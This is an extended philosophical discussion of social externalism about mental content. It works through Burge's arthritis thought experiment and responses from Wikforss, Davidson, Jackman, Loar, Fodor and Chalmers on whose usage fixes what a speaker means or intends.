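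Burge rejected this redescription mainly because he thought "arthritis" conveys the patient's own point of view, since the patient thinks of the condition in his thigh that it is arthritis. McKinsey answers that this could mean only that the patient thinks, of the condition in his thigh and of arthritis, that the first is the second. The exchange is inconclusive, but it matters less to someone who has to act on the patient's wishes. If the first father thinks of arthritis as whatever doctors mean by the word, his hope for his daughter still concerns the joint disease, and his counterpart's still concerns the wider class. McKinsey can deny that the hopes differ in the way that matters for classifying mental states, but he has to accept that different events would fulfill them.

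Another suggestion is that the patient is too confused for his belief to have any definite content. This is more defensible than it may sound, because his belief that he has arthritis in his ankles would be true whether it concerned arthritis or tharthritis. Much of what he thinks could therefore be right even if nothing settled which of the two he had in mind. But his belief about his thigh would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false, whereas the doctor says it is false and the patient agrees.

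The patient might instead have a private notion, tharthritis, that covers his thigh as well as his joints. In that case he believed that he had tharthritis in his thigh, and he may well have been right. His reaction to the doctor is then puzzling, because a man whose belief was true has no reason to give it up, although he might apologize for expressing it badly.

According to the remaining redescription, the patient's error is only about a word. He wrongly believes that "arthritis" is the name for what is wrong with his thigh, but has no false belief about the disease itself. Burge could accept that the patient is mistaken about the word, but this doesn't show that it is his only mistake. People who misunderstand a word often form false beliefs about the thing it stands for. Burge also rejected the idea of a purely conceptual mistake, one that involves no error about the world. And many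 of the patient's attitudes are not about language. If he hopes that his daughter will never get arthritis, the medical profession couldn't fulfill his hope by changing the name of the disease.

### What the patient's correction proves

Several of these replies rely on the patient accepting the doctor's correction. Wikforss points out that people normally accept correction even when they have completely misunderstood a word. The man who calls his fruit drink "orangutan" would accept correction too, yet Burge agrees that he was never thinking about apes. So accepting correction can't by itself show that someone had the standard concept all along. Wikforss also accuses Burge of being selectively charitable. She asks why, if rationality requires us to reinterpret this man, it doesn't require us to reinterpret everyone who departs from common usage.

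The way people accept correction also supports Burge's description. The man with the fruit drink would presumably say that he had been using the wrong word, not that he had been wrong about his breakfast. But Burge's patient then asks what is the matter with his thigh, as if he had lost an explanation of his pain and not just a name for it. If he had merely expressed himself badly, he would think that he already knew the answer.

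But Burge chose how his patient reacts, and other patients would react differently. One might say, "Call it what you like, it's the same thing I have in my ankles." This man still has a belief about his disease, but he doesn't seem to care how doctors classify it, and "tharthritis" may describe what he thinks better. It would be odd to insist that he had the same belief as Burge's patient just because they used the same sentence. Their different reactions would also reflect an internal difference between them, which an internalist can accept. The externalist's claim is about a patient who would react as Burge described in both communities, and who would therefore end up with different answers from the doctors in each.

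### Whether the two patients share a concept

That last point bears on an objection from Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, Crane sees no reason to think the patient has different concepts in the two communities, because his dispositions are exactly the same in both. In each, he has the concept of tharthritis, lacks the concept of arthritis, and believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh. The only difference is that his words express this belief correctly in the second community and incorrectly in the first.

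Crane's description is simple and explains why the two patients would behave alike until somebody answered them, but it is less convincing about what happens next. Both patients are disposed to let a doctor settle what counts as arthritis, and in the first community this disposition leads the patient to abandon the belief that Crane says was true. Crane could reply that the patient adopts a new concept when the doctor corrects him and then mistakes his old belief for a false one. This reply is coherent, but it requires the patient to be wrong about his own earlier belief as well as about the word.

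Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, argues against the general strategy of giving mistaken speakers concepts of their own, which Donald Davidson also favored. If one person thinks that elms have dark green, oval leaves and another denies it, the strategy could imply that they are talking about different trees and so don't disagree at all. The more disagreements internalists treat this way, the fewer thoughts any two people can share.

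Georgalis, in a 1999 paper, avoids this by taking the opposite approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that in both communities the patient literally believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and that it is wrong to say he believes he has tharthritis. The second patient is awkward for this view. If "arthritis" in this report has its ordinary English meaning, his belief is false, even though his doctor and neighbors would tell him he was right and his dictionary's definition would support him.

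### Was it a conceptual error?

Wikforss also thinks that the two patients share the ordinary concept, and she explains why more fully. She grants that the first patient has a false belief about arthritis, but denies that his error is about the concept. The best-known version of her argument is in a 2001 paper, to which Sawyer replied.

Wikforss first considers what would follow if "arthritis affects only the joints" were an ordinary claim about the world. The second community rejects that claim, but communities can disagree about a disease while using its name in the same sense. Doctors there might have discovered that a virus causes the inflammation of the joints and also inflames ligaments. The second community could even be, in her phrase, "our future community" after medical progress. The two patients would then have the same belief about the same disease, and usage would make no difference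 to the belief's content.

Burge can rule this out only by treating "arthritis affects only the joints" as true by virtue of the concept, so that anyone who rejects it must be using the word in another sense. Wikforss doubts that he is entitled to do this. Burge professed to agree with the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He relied on a looser distinction, in which an error is conceptual if one could correct it by consulting a dictionary. But dictionaries change when theories change, and a new definition does not prove that the word has a new meaning.

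Sawyer replies that Wikforss confuses the position of the patient's neighbors with that of the person telling the story. For all the neighbors know, their doctors have the wrong theory and arthritis does occur in thighs. But Burge stipulated that the word "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, and an author can stipulate what happens in his own thought experiment.

Wikforss had partly anticipated this. She argued that if Burge were only describing a possible language, he couldn't appeal to readers' intuitions about English, as he does throughout. Sawyer's better point is that conceptual errors surely do occur sometimes. She distinguishes people who can't reliably tell which things a word applies to from people who can but have a false theory of those things. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" belongs to the first group, and it is natural to say that she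 only partly grasps the concept. The patient is like her because he applies "arthritis" to the wrong ailments.

A difference in theory is even harder to blame when a word's definition is purely conventional. Suppose a lodger thinks that a fortnight is ten days, and tells her landlady that she intends to return in a fortnight. Nobody would say that another community that used "fortnight" for ten days had a rival theory of fortnights, so Wikforss's explanation is not available here. But the example doesn't straightforwardly support Burge, because it is also tempting to say that the lodger intends to return in ten days, especially if she has already bought a train ticket for that date. When a conceptual error is clearest, there may be the least reason to think that common usage determines what the speaker intends.

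### Doubting that sofas are furniture

In his later paper "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), Burge offered another argument, which doesn't rely on the speaker misunderstanding anything. Sawyer uses it as her second reply to Wikforss.

The protagonist, whom Sawyer calls A, speaks English well, uses "sofa" reliably and knows what everyone says about sofas. He then begins to wonder whether sofas are works of art or religious artifacts that everyone mistakes for furniture to sit on. He proposes sensible tests and is willing to accept the results. A is eccentric, but he knows how people use the word. A dictionary wouldn't help him, because he doubts what it says.

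His counterpart, B, has the same physical history in a place where there are no sofas. The objects that look like sofas there are works of art or religious artifacts, and most would collapse if a person sat on them. Sawyer calls them "safos". B mistakenly assumes that most people consider them furniture, and like A, he comes to doubt that they are. B's doubt is correct, since safos are not furniture. A is wrong about sofas, although he is right about what other people think. Burge concluded that the two men have different thoughts, even though neither misunderstands a concept. The same kind of example would work for any substantive notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties, because someone can have an unorthodox theory about any of them.

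The sofa example depends on Burge's account of how definitions arise. The most competent speakers reflect on typical examples of sofas and agree on a description, such as "upholstered furniture for two or more people to sit on". Their agreement fixes what the word means in the language. But they are trying to describe the examples, and they could all describe them badly. A can therefore question the definition while still thinking about sofas. This also weakens the objection that Burge's original patient must hold the absurd belief that he has inflamed joints in his thigh. If a person can coherently doubt that sofas are furniture for sitting on, perhaps a person can believe he has arthritis somewhere without believing that he has inflamed joints there. Frances (2016) argues more generally that internalist arguments of this type, which rely on premises about concepts and rationality, have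 many flaws and cannot be repaired.

The sofa case is a good answer to Wikforss if the question is whether internalism is true. The two communities can't just have different theories of the same objects, because the objects are different. But the case is less direct evidence about the role of common usage, because A and B live among different objects as well as different speakers. Burge took the example to show that social practices are often "not the final arbiter" of what people think. Sawyer accepts that one might call the result "broad physical externalism" instead of social externalism, but says it is a problem for Wikforss either way.

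Of Burge's two examples, the arthritis case more directly supports the claim that intentions depend on a linguistic community, because it is the only one that changes only other people's usage. But it requires a person who only partly understands his own concept. In the sofa example, if A orders a sofa for his private chapel, an ordinary sofa will fulfill his order, but the reason may have as much to do with the sofas he has seen and sat on as with what other people call them.

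## Using the wrong word, and when the speaker's own meaning counts

Burge usually took a speaker's words in their community's sense, but he made an exception for the man who thought an orangutan was a fruit drink. Suppose a client asks a gardener for a "weeping widow" beside the pond. The gardener plants a willow, and she is delighted. We would say that she wanted a willow all along, despite the word she used.

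Burge attributed the difference between such people and his arthritis patient to how severe the misunderstanding is. But the client who says "widow" for "willow" knows what willows and widows are, while the patient is wrong about a disease. The client's error is arguably milder, yet hers is the case where we set aside common usage and go by what the speaker meant. So something other than severity must explain the difference.

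### Mrs. Malaprop and her listeners

Mistakes like the client's are called malapropisms, after Mrs. Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson argued that philosophers had been wrong to treat them as curiosities. Listeners cope all the time with slips, nicknames, garbled sentences and words they have never heard before. They often understand the speaker even when the mistake is their own. Davidson once read a magazine article that used "malaprop" as an ordinary noun, and he wrongly took this for an error but still understood the writer.

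Davidson wanted to explain "first meaning", roughly what a speaker intends the listener to take her words to mean before any irony or metaphor. It usually matches the dictionary meaning but need not. In *The Reality of Language*, Lepore and Ludwig imagine someone who has just heard Mrs. Malaprop and remarks ironically, "And that's a nice derangement of words." The first meaning of "derangement" is *arrangement*, and a listener has to grasp that for the irony to work.

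Philosophers commonly assume that people understand each other because they have learned the same conventions in advance. Davidson tested this assumption by asking how a speaker and a listener interpret words before and during a conversation. He called each way of interpreting them a theory, although he did not think anyone consciously holds one.

| | Prior theory | Passing theory |
|---|---|---|
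| Listener | how he is ready to interpret her before she speaks | how he does interpret her |
| Speaker | how she believes he is ready to interpret her | how she intends him to interpret her |

Before the client speaks, the gardener is ready to take "widow" in its ordinary sense. When he hears her request, he revises this and takes "widow" to mean willow, because widows don't grow beside ponds, the word sounds like "willow", and willows are described as weeping. She already expected him to understand it that way, so she has nothing to revise. Their passing theories now agree, which on Davidson's account is all that understanding requires. Davidson spoke of a whole theory, and not just a lucky guess about one word, because "widow" has to play the role of "willow" in other sentences too. If she asks how tall widows grow, the gardener can answer because he knows she means willows.

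On this account, knowing a community's conventions is not enough to understand a speaker, because a gardener who knew only the conventions would have been baffled. Davidson thought it was not necessary either. Neither party learned the passing theory beforehand, and the prior theories they brought to the conversation did not have to match. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is a clearly defined structure that people first acquire and then apply.

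None of this lets people mean whatever they like. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument" and admits that Alice can't know this until he tells her. Davidson denied that Humpty Dumpty means that by "glory", because a speaker can't intend a listener to arrive at an interpretation that the speaker knows the listener can't work out. The client by the pond can have the required intention because she fully expects the gardener to understand her.

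The claim that conventions are insufficient is hard to deny. Lepore and Ludwig point out that even when a speaker uses every word correctly, the listener needs some reason to think she is. The claim that conventions are unnecessary is weaker. The gardener could understand "widow" as "willow" only because he knew what "willow" ordinarily means. Simpson (2003), in *Interpretation and Skill*, considers this claim the major weakness of Davidson's original argument, and *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism* likewise finds a good case that conventions are insufficient but not that we can generally do without them. Lepore and Ludwig defend the claim only as a possibility in principle. They say that two gods who knew all of each other's dispositions could talk without relying on any past usage, but human beings could not. Davidson himself called knowledge of conventions a crutch that people can't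 do without in practice.

### Davidson's case against Burge

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), Davidson rejected Burge's idea that a person's thoughts depend on the linguistic habits of the people around them. He agreed with Putnam, though, that the circumstances in which people learn and use a word help to fix what it means. He even held that if lightning turned a dead tree into an exact copy of him, the copy would at first have no thoughts, because it would have no history of dealing with the world.

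Davidson had himself misunderstood the word "arthritis". He thought it covered only joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits, and he did not know that gout counted. Suppose he and a better-informed friend each tell a man named Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they have expressed the same belief. Davidson suspected that people would say so only because it is the "lazy way" to report a belief when little depends on it. If Smith had to relay the news to a distant doctor trying to make a diagnosis by telephone, he would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson concluded from the need for this addition that the simple report was not quite right, since the content of one belief depends on the contents of others.

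As Davidson recognized, Burge could answer that the simple report is true but misleading. The wording of Smith's addition also favors Burge. Smith says that Davidson thinks *arthritis* must come from calcium deposits, which is a mistake about arthritis in the ordinary sense. If Davidson's word had meant a narrower condition that involves calcium by definition, he would not have been mistaken about that condition, and Smith's addition would be as inaccurate as the report it was supposed to improve.

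Davidson also objected that, on Burge's view, people who are partly wrong about what a word means are partly wrong about what they believe. Burge thought such partial understanding was very common. The objection seems weaker if, as Burge held, people can know what they are thinking without being able to explain it correctly. The objection is stronger for intentions. A customer who orders a sofa, but thinks wide armchairs are sofas, can say what she wants and still fail to pick it out in the showroom.

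Davidson's stronger objection concerns responsibility. Burge had pointed out that people hold themselves and others to the standards of the community. Davidson replied that there are often good practical reasons to treat someone as committed to the usual meaning of her words, but that these have nothing directly to do with what she had in mind. If the customer signs an order for a sofa, the shop may be entitled to deliver one and charge her for it, even if that isn't what she wanted.

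### What Dummett conceded

The British philosopher Michael Dummett debated these matters with Davidson for two decades. In his first reply, in 1986, he accepted that malapropisms occur but did not see how they could show that there are no languages. He also argued that Davidson's own work on meaning would collapse if they did show this. Lepore and Ludwig agree that Davidson still needs languages in some sense, since a passing theory has to be a theory of something, even if only one person speaks it, and only briefly. They think Davidson refuted a very specific idea of a language, which they doubt anyone ever held. On that idea, a language has conventions that people must learn in advance, and knowing the language is both necessary and sufficient for understanding its speakers.

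According to Lepore and Ludwig, Dummett conceded in 1994 that sharing a language in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. He denied that this made a common language unimportant. He argued that even if two people conversed in different vocabularies, each would have to understand the other's words and so could presumably use them, and they would therefore share a language. In *The Social Aspect of Language*, Davidson (1994) held that Dummett had misplaced the social element in speech. In Davidson's view, what matters is that somebody else can understand the speaker as she intends, which doesn't require her to talk like anyone else.

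Lepore and Ludwig doubt that the two were very far apart. They suggest that, given human limitations, the public language does come first, because listeners assume standard usage unless they have a reason not to. Davidson had similarly said that a person ordering a crate of lemons from a stranger can usually do no better than assume the stranger will take the words in the standard way.

Common usage is therefore important evidence of what a client intends, but it doesn't follow that usage makes her intention what it is. A gardener who assumes that "elm" means elm can be misled, as would have happened with the widow. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, defends the bolder claim that people's beliefs, desires and intentions derive partly from the meanings of sentences in their public language. Malapropisms don't refute this claim. The client by the pond said the wrong word,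 but her thought about willows might still depend partly on the shared word "willow".

### When the speaker relies on other people

Jackman argues in *Individualism and Interpretation* that Burge can be right about the patient without Davidson giving up his main idea. He holds that whether other people's usage counts depends on the speaker's own attitudes, a view he calls methodological individualism. Where that usage does count, it helps determine what the speaker means. He contrasts methodological individualism with ascriptional individualism, the view that what people mean by their words never depends on how others use them. Jackman thinks Davidson opposed Burge partly because Davidson did not always distinguish the two.

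Suppose a man insists on calling stools "chairs", although he knows that nobody else does, and warns newcomers about it. As Jackman says, it would be perverse to accuse him of having false beliefs about chairs. Burge's patient is different, because he is consulting a doctor and presumably intends to use the word as doctors do. He need not have put this intention into words. It shows in how he resolves the conflict among his beliefs when he learns that what the doctor calls arthritis can't occur in the thigh. He keeps the beliefs that agree with the doctor's usage and drops the one that doesn't.

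Davidson sometimes accepted that what a speaker means can depend on other speakers. Jackman cites Davidson's remark that he would mean porcupine by "porcupine" even if he applied the word to echidnas as well, and his admission that experts can settle which trees "elm" refers to. Davidson insisted only that not everybody can rely on somebody else, because if everyone meant by "elm" whatever others mean by it, the word would refer to nothing.

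Jackman thinks that what a speaker means depends heavily on the setting. If the patient complains to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. This is plausible for a passing remark but harder to extend to hopes and intentions. A man who hopes that his daughter will never get arthritis need not be talking to anyone, so there may be no audience to determine whose usage he is relying on. And if the patient complains about his arthritis first to his brother and then to his doctor, he will think that he has told them both the same thing.

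### Speaker's reference and a three-word will

In a 1977 paper, the American philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's word refers to. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but they are also talking about Smith. On Kripke's account, a speaker's general intention to use the name for a certain man fixes what the name refers to, while a specific intention on a given occasion fixes whom the speaker refers to. These speakers believe that both intentions pick out the same man.

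Davidson drew a similar distinction between misdescribing someone and using a malapropism. A speaker who says "the murderer" while thinking of an innocent person uses the phrase with its usual meaning to refer to someone it doesn't describe. In a malapropism, the word takes on a new meaning for the occasion.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. In *Thorn v. Dickens* (1906), an English court interpreted a man's will that read "all for mother". He used to call his wife "mother", so the court ruled in her favor. Perhaps "mother" was simply her name in that household. Or perhaps the word had its usual meaning and he used it, as many husbands with children do, to refer to the mother of the family. Either way, an executor who knew English perfectly but did not know the man could have given everything to the wrong woman.

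Anyone carrying out this man's intention therefore had to know how he in particular talked. But the case is a poor argument for ignoring other people's usage altogether, because the executor still had to read "all" and "for" as ordinary English, and a household's name for one of its members is itself common usage within a small group.

A judge interpreting a will has to decide who gets the property, using a document whose writer can no longer explain it and rules about which evidence to hear. lawreports.nz (1924) records a New Zealand dispute in which a man had left an annuity to "my wife", and both his lawful wife and his de facto wife claimed it. One issue was whether the court could admit evidence from outside the will to show that he had not used "wife" in its strict sense. A presumption in favor of the strict sense is a sensible protection against invented stories about the dead, but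 a judge can apply it without holding any view about mental content, such as what determines which woman a thought is about.

### Correcting the word or correcting the belief

Jackman's proposal needs some way to tell when a person is relying on other people's usage. One possible test is to imagine telling the speaker that her word doesn't apply to what she has in mind. If she would change the word and keep her belief or plan, her own meaning counts. If she would instead keep the word and change her belief or plan, she was relying on common usage, so that is what counts.

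When corrected, the man with the fruit drink changes only the word, as does the client by the pond, who says "willow" instead. The man who left "all for mother" would presumably have answered that he knew who his mother was. Burge's patient, however, keeps the word and gives up his belief, as would a client who sent back a beech and asked again for an elm. The test sorts these cases by what people give up when they accept correction, however severe their mistakes were. It therefore also meets Wikforss's point about accepting correction.

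Externalists can accept this test, since Burge's two patients are equally ready to defer but their doctors use the word differently. But the test limits step 1 of the four-step argument. A community's usage helps to fix what a person intends only when that person relies on that usage for the word in question.

According to Jackman, Davidson thought that a patient who defers to the doctor is changing what he means by "arthritis" so that the two can talk more easily. If so, his reaction shows what he means afterwards, not what he meant before. This account fits someone who cheerfully adopts an expert's word better than it fits Burge's patient, who loses his explanation for the pain.

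The test works badly when a speaker uses one word for two things that she believes are the same. Suppose a woman thinks that "baking soda" and "baking powder" are two names for one product. She asks her brother to buy baking soda, both because her recipe calls for it and because she has run out of her usual product, which is actually baking powder. If he tells her that her usual product is called baking powder, she may say that she meant that. If he instead tells her that her recipe calls for something different from what she has been using, she may say that she has been using the wrong thing and wants baking soda.

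Both answers would be sincere, and the test gives opposite results depending on which fact he mentions first. Like Kripke's speakers, she had two intentions and assumed that they picked out the same thing. Correcting her forces her to choose between them, so her answer is partly a report of what she wanted when she asked and partly a new decision. If her brother is already at the shop and can't reach her, looking up the words won't settle what to buy, but he might guess right if he knows what she plans to bake.

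## Two words for one disease, and the difference between predicting and satisfying

The woman who asked for baking soda mistook two products for one. People also make the opposite mistake of taking one thing for two, and Brian Loar built an argument on such a case in his 1988 paper "Social Content and Psychological Content". He accepted Burge's account of how we report people's beliefs but denied that these reports capture the contents that explain what people do.

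### One disease, two treatments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the case in which a woman named Jane, like Burge's patient, thinks that arthritis can occur outside the joints and calls the ailment in her thigh "arthritis". She studies French and learns that "arthrite" means a disease of the joints only. The two words are translations of each other, but Jane thinks they name different diseases, and she decides that the trouble in her knee is arthrite. If a French doctor offers her a cure for arthrite, she will accept it and keep looking for a cure for her thigh.

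If Burge is right about his patient, two of Jane's beliefs make "Jane believes that she has arthritis" true. Her belief about her thigh does so because her English word means arthritis, and her belief about her knee does so because "arthritis" is the correct translation of her French word. Someone who knew only that the report was true could not predict that she would accept the cure and then keep looking.

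Loar's own example shows more exactly how prediction fails. As Egan (1991) describes it in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears of arthrite and, being a bit of a hypochondriac, concludes that he has that in his ankles too. He also believes, in English, that if he has arthritis in his ankles he should take aspirin. Only his English belief about his ankles combines with this one to make him take an aspirin. If he had only the French belief about his ankles, he would not take aspirin, even though it would still be true to report that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles and believes he should take aspirin if he does.

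These cases are variations on a puzzle that Kripke published in 1979 without offering a solution. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, picks up English from the people around him, and comes to accept the sentence "London is not pretty". He never learns that Londres is London. If we translate his French in the usual way, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he has made no error of reasoning, and reflection alone would not reveal the contradiction to him.

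### Social and psychological content

Loar concluded that a belief has two kinds of content. The "that" clause in an ordinary report of the belief gives its social content, which depends on how the community uses the words in the clause. Its psychological content is how the thinker conceives of things, which Loar tied to how the belief interacts with other beliefs, perception and behavior. Paul's two beliefs about his ankles have the same social content but different psychological contents.

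Loar also argued that beliefs with different social contents can have the same psychological content. He imagined a diary whose author lived either on Earth or on Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." Readers can explain why the author stayed ashore without knowing which planet she lived on. If someone objects that she may never have encountered water, they can say that she thought the liquid in the local lakes and oceans was too rough. This explanation covers both possible authors, although different reports are true of them. If Loar is right, Burge's argument shows that his two patients need different reports, but not that they differ in what explains their behavior.

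One might try to report Paul's beliefs more carefully, by saying that he believes he has an ailment called "arthritis" and also believes he has an ailment called "arthrite". Egan replies that Paul's beliefs about his ankles don't seem to be about words. She adds that "he believes that he has arthrite in his ankles" is not a well-formed sentence of any language. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, still finds it very implausible that no "that" clause could capture how a person conceives of something. Such clauses express propositions, and Pitt thinks conceiving of things in a certain way consists in thinking certain propositions. McKinsey likewise holds that some ordinary reports state narrow content, namely those in which every word after "that" has a narrow meaning.

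Pitt also complains that Loar's account lets one belief have two contradictory contents. Suppose a man thinks that some of the animals people call cats are giant salamanders that mimic cats, and that his neighbor owns one. He mutters, "There's that cat again", and his aunt reports that he believes there is a cat in the yard. On Loar's account, his belief has the social content that a feline mammal is in the yard and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there. Pitt would rather say that the aunt's report is natural and useful but not literally true. Heck suggests a milder view, on which a report can be true even if its "that" clause doesn't exactly match the content of any of the person's beliefs.

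In *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, Buckley explains that Burge distinguished a concept from a person's conception of it, which is roughly how that person would explain the word. An externalist could then say that Jane has one concept of arthritis and two conceptions, only one of which allows arthritis to occur in the thigh. The internalist Gabriel Segal relies on the principle that if a rational person accepts a claim made with one word and denies the same claim made with another, the words express different concepts for that person. This principle would give Jane two concepts. Joseph Owens objects that it assumes people can tell by reflection whether two of their thoughts have the same content. Buckley suggests that the principle is right about conceptions and that Burge is right about concepts.

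### Finer content may still be wide

Jane's case is good evidence that ordinary reports can be too coarse to predict what someone will do, but much weaker evidence that the content they leave out is narrow. To establish that it is narrow, Loar would have to show that all of Jane's internal duplicates share it, wherever they live.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker replied to Loar in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, he agreed that cases like Pierre's require a distinction between how the thinker takes the world to be and what the "that" clause expresses. But he did not think the thinker's view of the world was "any less causally and socially infected" than the language of the report. For example, Jane's two ways of thinking about arthritis may differ partly because she got one from English speakers and the other from French speakers,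 which is a fact about her surroundings.

The diary is better evidence for Loar, since its two possible authors could be duplicates. But the explanation that covers both uses words such as "liquid", which may also have wide contents. A third duplicate could live where people use "liquid" for very fine grains of solid matter, and the explanation would not fit her. Loar's paraphrase removes one way the diarist's thoughts depend on her surroundings but may leave others.

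Bryan Frances argues in *On the Explanatory Deficiencies of Linguistic Content* (1999) that the contents of ordinary "that" clauses are enough to handle the cases that led Loar to his view. For Jane, it would help to add that she believes she has different diseases in her knee and thigh, and that the doctor's cure is only for the one in her knee. Anyone who knew this could predict that she would keep looking. Such additions are harder to find for someone who knows only the names of the two supposed diseases, because the only beliefs that distinguish them may be about words.

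### Narrow content as a function

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defined the narrow content of a thought as a function that assigns one wide content to each context. His reason was that what two duplicates share should, together with their surroundings, determine the wide contents that differ between them. A context has to include the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, because someone who moved from Earth to Twin Earth this morning would still be thinking about water.

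Let N be the narrow content of the thought that Burge's patient expresses by saying "I have arthritis in my thigh". Let c1 be the context in which other people use "arthritis" only for the joint disease, and c2 the one in which they use it for the wider class of ailments, tharthritis. Then:

- N(c1) = that he has arthritis in his thigh
- N(c2) = that he has tharthritis in his thigh

The two patients share N, but they are in different contexts, so their thoughts have different wide contents.

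The same method can separate Jane's two beliefs. Let A be the function for her word "arthritis" and F the function for her word "arthrite", and suppose French doctors use "arthrite" for the joint disease in both contexts.

| Context | Value of A ("arthritis") | Value of F ("arthrite") |
|---|---|---|
| c1: English speakers use "arthritis" for the joint disease only | arthritis | arthritis |
| c2: English speakers use "arthritis" for the wider class | tharthritis | arthritis |

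Jane lives in c1, where the two functions have the same value, so her words name the same disease. But functions are identical only if they have the same value in every context, and these differ in c2. Her two beliefs can therefore have different narrow contents even though an ordinary report gives them the same wide content.

The course notes *views of narrow content* discuss a simpler definition that would lose this advantage. On this definition, a person is in a certain narrow state whenever some duplicate of that person is in the corresponding wide state. Jane's belief that she has arthritis and her belief that she has arthrite are the same wide state, so they would also be the same narrow state.

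Fodor acknowledged that narrow content, as he defined it, is impossible to put into words, because English sentences have wide contents. Ned Block added that the definition does not specify what must stay the same when we imagine a thought in another context. Suppose a thought is something like a sentence in the brain. If only the sentence's form has to stay the same, the sentence that now means that water is wet will mean in some contexts that dogs have fur. If its wide content has to stay the same, the function will have the same value in every context and be useless. If its narrow content has to stay the same, the definition is circular.

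### Chalmers's two dimensions

David Chalmers offers a version of narrow content that avoids Block's problem. In *The Components of Content* (2002), he begins with the conclusions a thinker should draw about different ways the world might turn out to be. He calls a fully detailed way the world might turn out a scenario. Each scenario includes a marked person and time, which settle who the thinker is and when "now" is. A scenario verifies a thought if it would be irrational to accept that the scenario is actual and still deny the thought. The thought's narrow content, which Chalmers calls its epistemic intension, is a function that gives its truth value in each scenario. The actual thinker evaluates the thought in every scenario, so nobody has to imagine the same thought occurring somewhere else.

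Burge's patient, whom Chalmers calls Bert, defers to the people around him about what "arthritis" means. If he accepts that they use the word only for a disease of the joints, he should give up his view that arthritis sometimes occurs in the thigh. If he accepts that they use it for a disease that can occur in the thigh, he should keep that view. Twin Bert, who lives in the other community, should draw the same conclusions from the same suppositions. The two men therefore share a narrow content, although they are thinking of different diseases. For someone who defers, this content is roughly "whatever those I got the word from use it for".

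The gardener's client likewise has a concept of an elm that picks out, in each scenario, roughly what the people around her there call "elm". Chalmers concludes that the division of linguistic labor is compatible with internally determined content. He thinks Putnam was half right, because what is in the client's head determines which trees she is thinking of, but only together with facts about her actual surroundings.

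The second dimension concerns what would have been true if things had gone differently. Given that "arthritis" actually names a joint disease, arthritis would still have been a joint disease if people had used the word for hay fever. Chalmers calls the function that captures this dimension the subjunctive intension. It is wide, because Bert's concept picks out arthritis in every such alternative and Twin Bert's picks out tharthritis.

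One objection is that Chalmers turns thoughts about diseases into thoughts about words. A father who hopes that his daughter will never get arthritis is worried about her health, and he may never have thought about how anyone uses the word. In his *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"* (2002), Chalmers answers a related worry by saying that the thinker needs no separate belief describing the concept's content. The phrase "whatever those I got the word from use it for" is the theorist's description of how the father's judgments should respond to information. The father need not think it himself, just as a grammar can describe how people speak even if they know none of its rules. The second dimension also explains why renaming the disease wouldn't fulfill his hope.

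This is a good reply, but the description still fits some people better than others. Stalnaker asked what happens if Bert's language has no word "arthritis". Chalmers answers that Bert's thought then has no truth value, because using a concept deferentially presupposes a community that uses the word. That is plausible for the client, who knows little that distinguishes elms from beeches. But Burge's patient has had arthritis in his wrists for years. If he discovered that nobody had ever used the word, he would presumably still think that the condition in his wrists was painful. He relies on other people to settle what counts as arthritis, but perhaps he doesn't need them in order to think about it at all.

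### What a person will do and what would satisfy that person

Chalmers argues that narrow content is the kind that governs action. If he and his twin on Twin Earth each think that a pot needs more water, they both go to the sink, although their thoughts concern different liquids. Shared wide content is a poorer guide to what people will do. If Chalmers's pants catch fire while someone else is watching, both may believe that Chalmers's pants are on fire, but only Chalmers jumps into the river.

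Narrow content helps to predict how a person will respond to a given situation, but predicting which situations will arise also requires knowing about the person's surroundings. Burge's two patients, for example, share narrow content but react differently once their doctors give them different answers.

Suppose each patient asks a pharmacist for a leaflet about "arthritis", making the same movements and the same sounds. The first patient is asking for a leaflet about the joint disease, and the second is asking for one about the wider class of ailments. On Fodor's account, the narrow content they share doesn't determine which leaflet would satisfy either of them, because it has satisfaction conditions only relative to a context.

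Chalmers would put this differently, because he holds that narrow content has its own truth conditions. On his view, both requests could have the same condition, that the leaflet be about whatever is called "arthritis" by the people the patient got the word from. But to know which leaflet to hand over, a pharmacist would also have to know what those people use the word for. An ordinary pharmacist, like a gardener who can recognize elms, does know this, because she uses the word as they do.

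Chalmers suggests that the contents of desires are perhaps more deeply two-dimensional than those of beliefs. If a woman wishes she were two inches taller, her actual height determines what height she is wishing for, and we can then ask in which possible situations she would have it. Similarly, the usage of the father's community determines what he hopes his daughter will avoid, and her health determines whether she avoids it.

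| How the father's community uses "arthritis" | She stays healthy | She gets only a rheumatoid ailment in her thigh | She gets the joint disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| for the joint disease only | fulfilled | fulfilled | disappointed |
| for the wider class | fulfilled | disappointed | disappointed |

The table is narrow because fathers in both communities share it. Each father's community determines which row gives the satisfaction conditions of his hope. Someone who knew the whole table could predict what both fathers would do to protect their daughters without knowing whether an ailment in the thigh would frustrate either father's hope. But the rows differ in only one column, and anyone who kept a daughter free of every rheumatoid ailment would fulfill her father's hope in either community.

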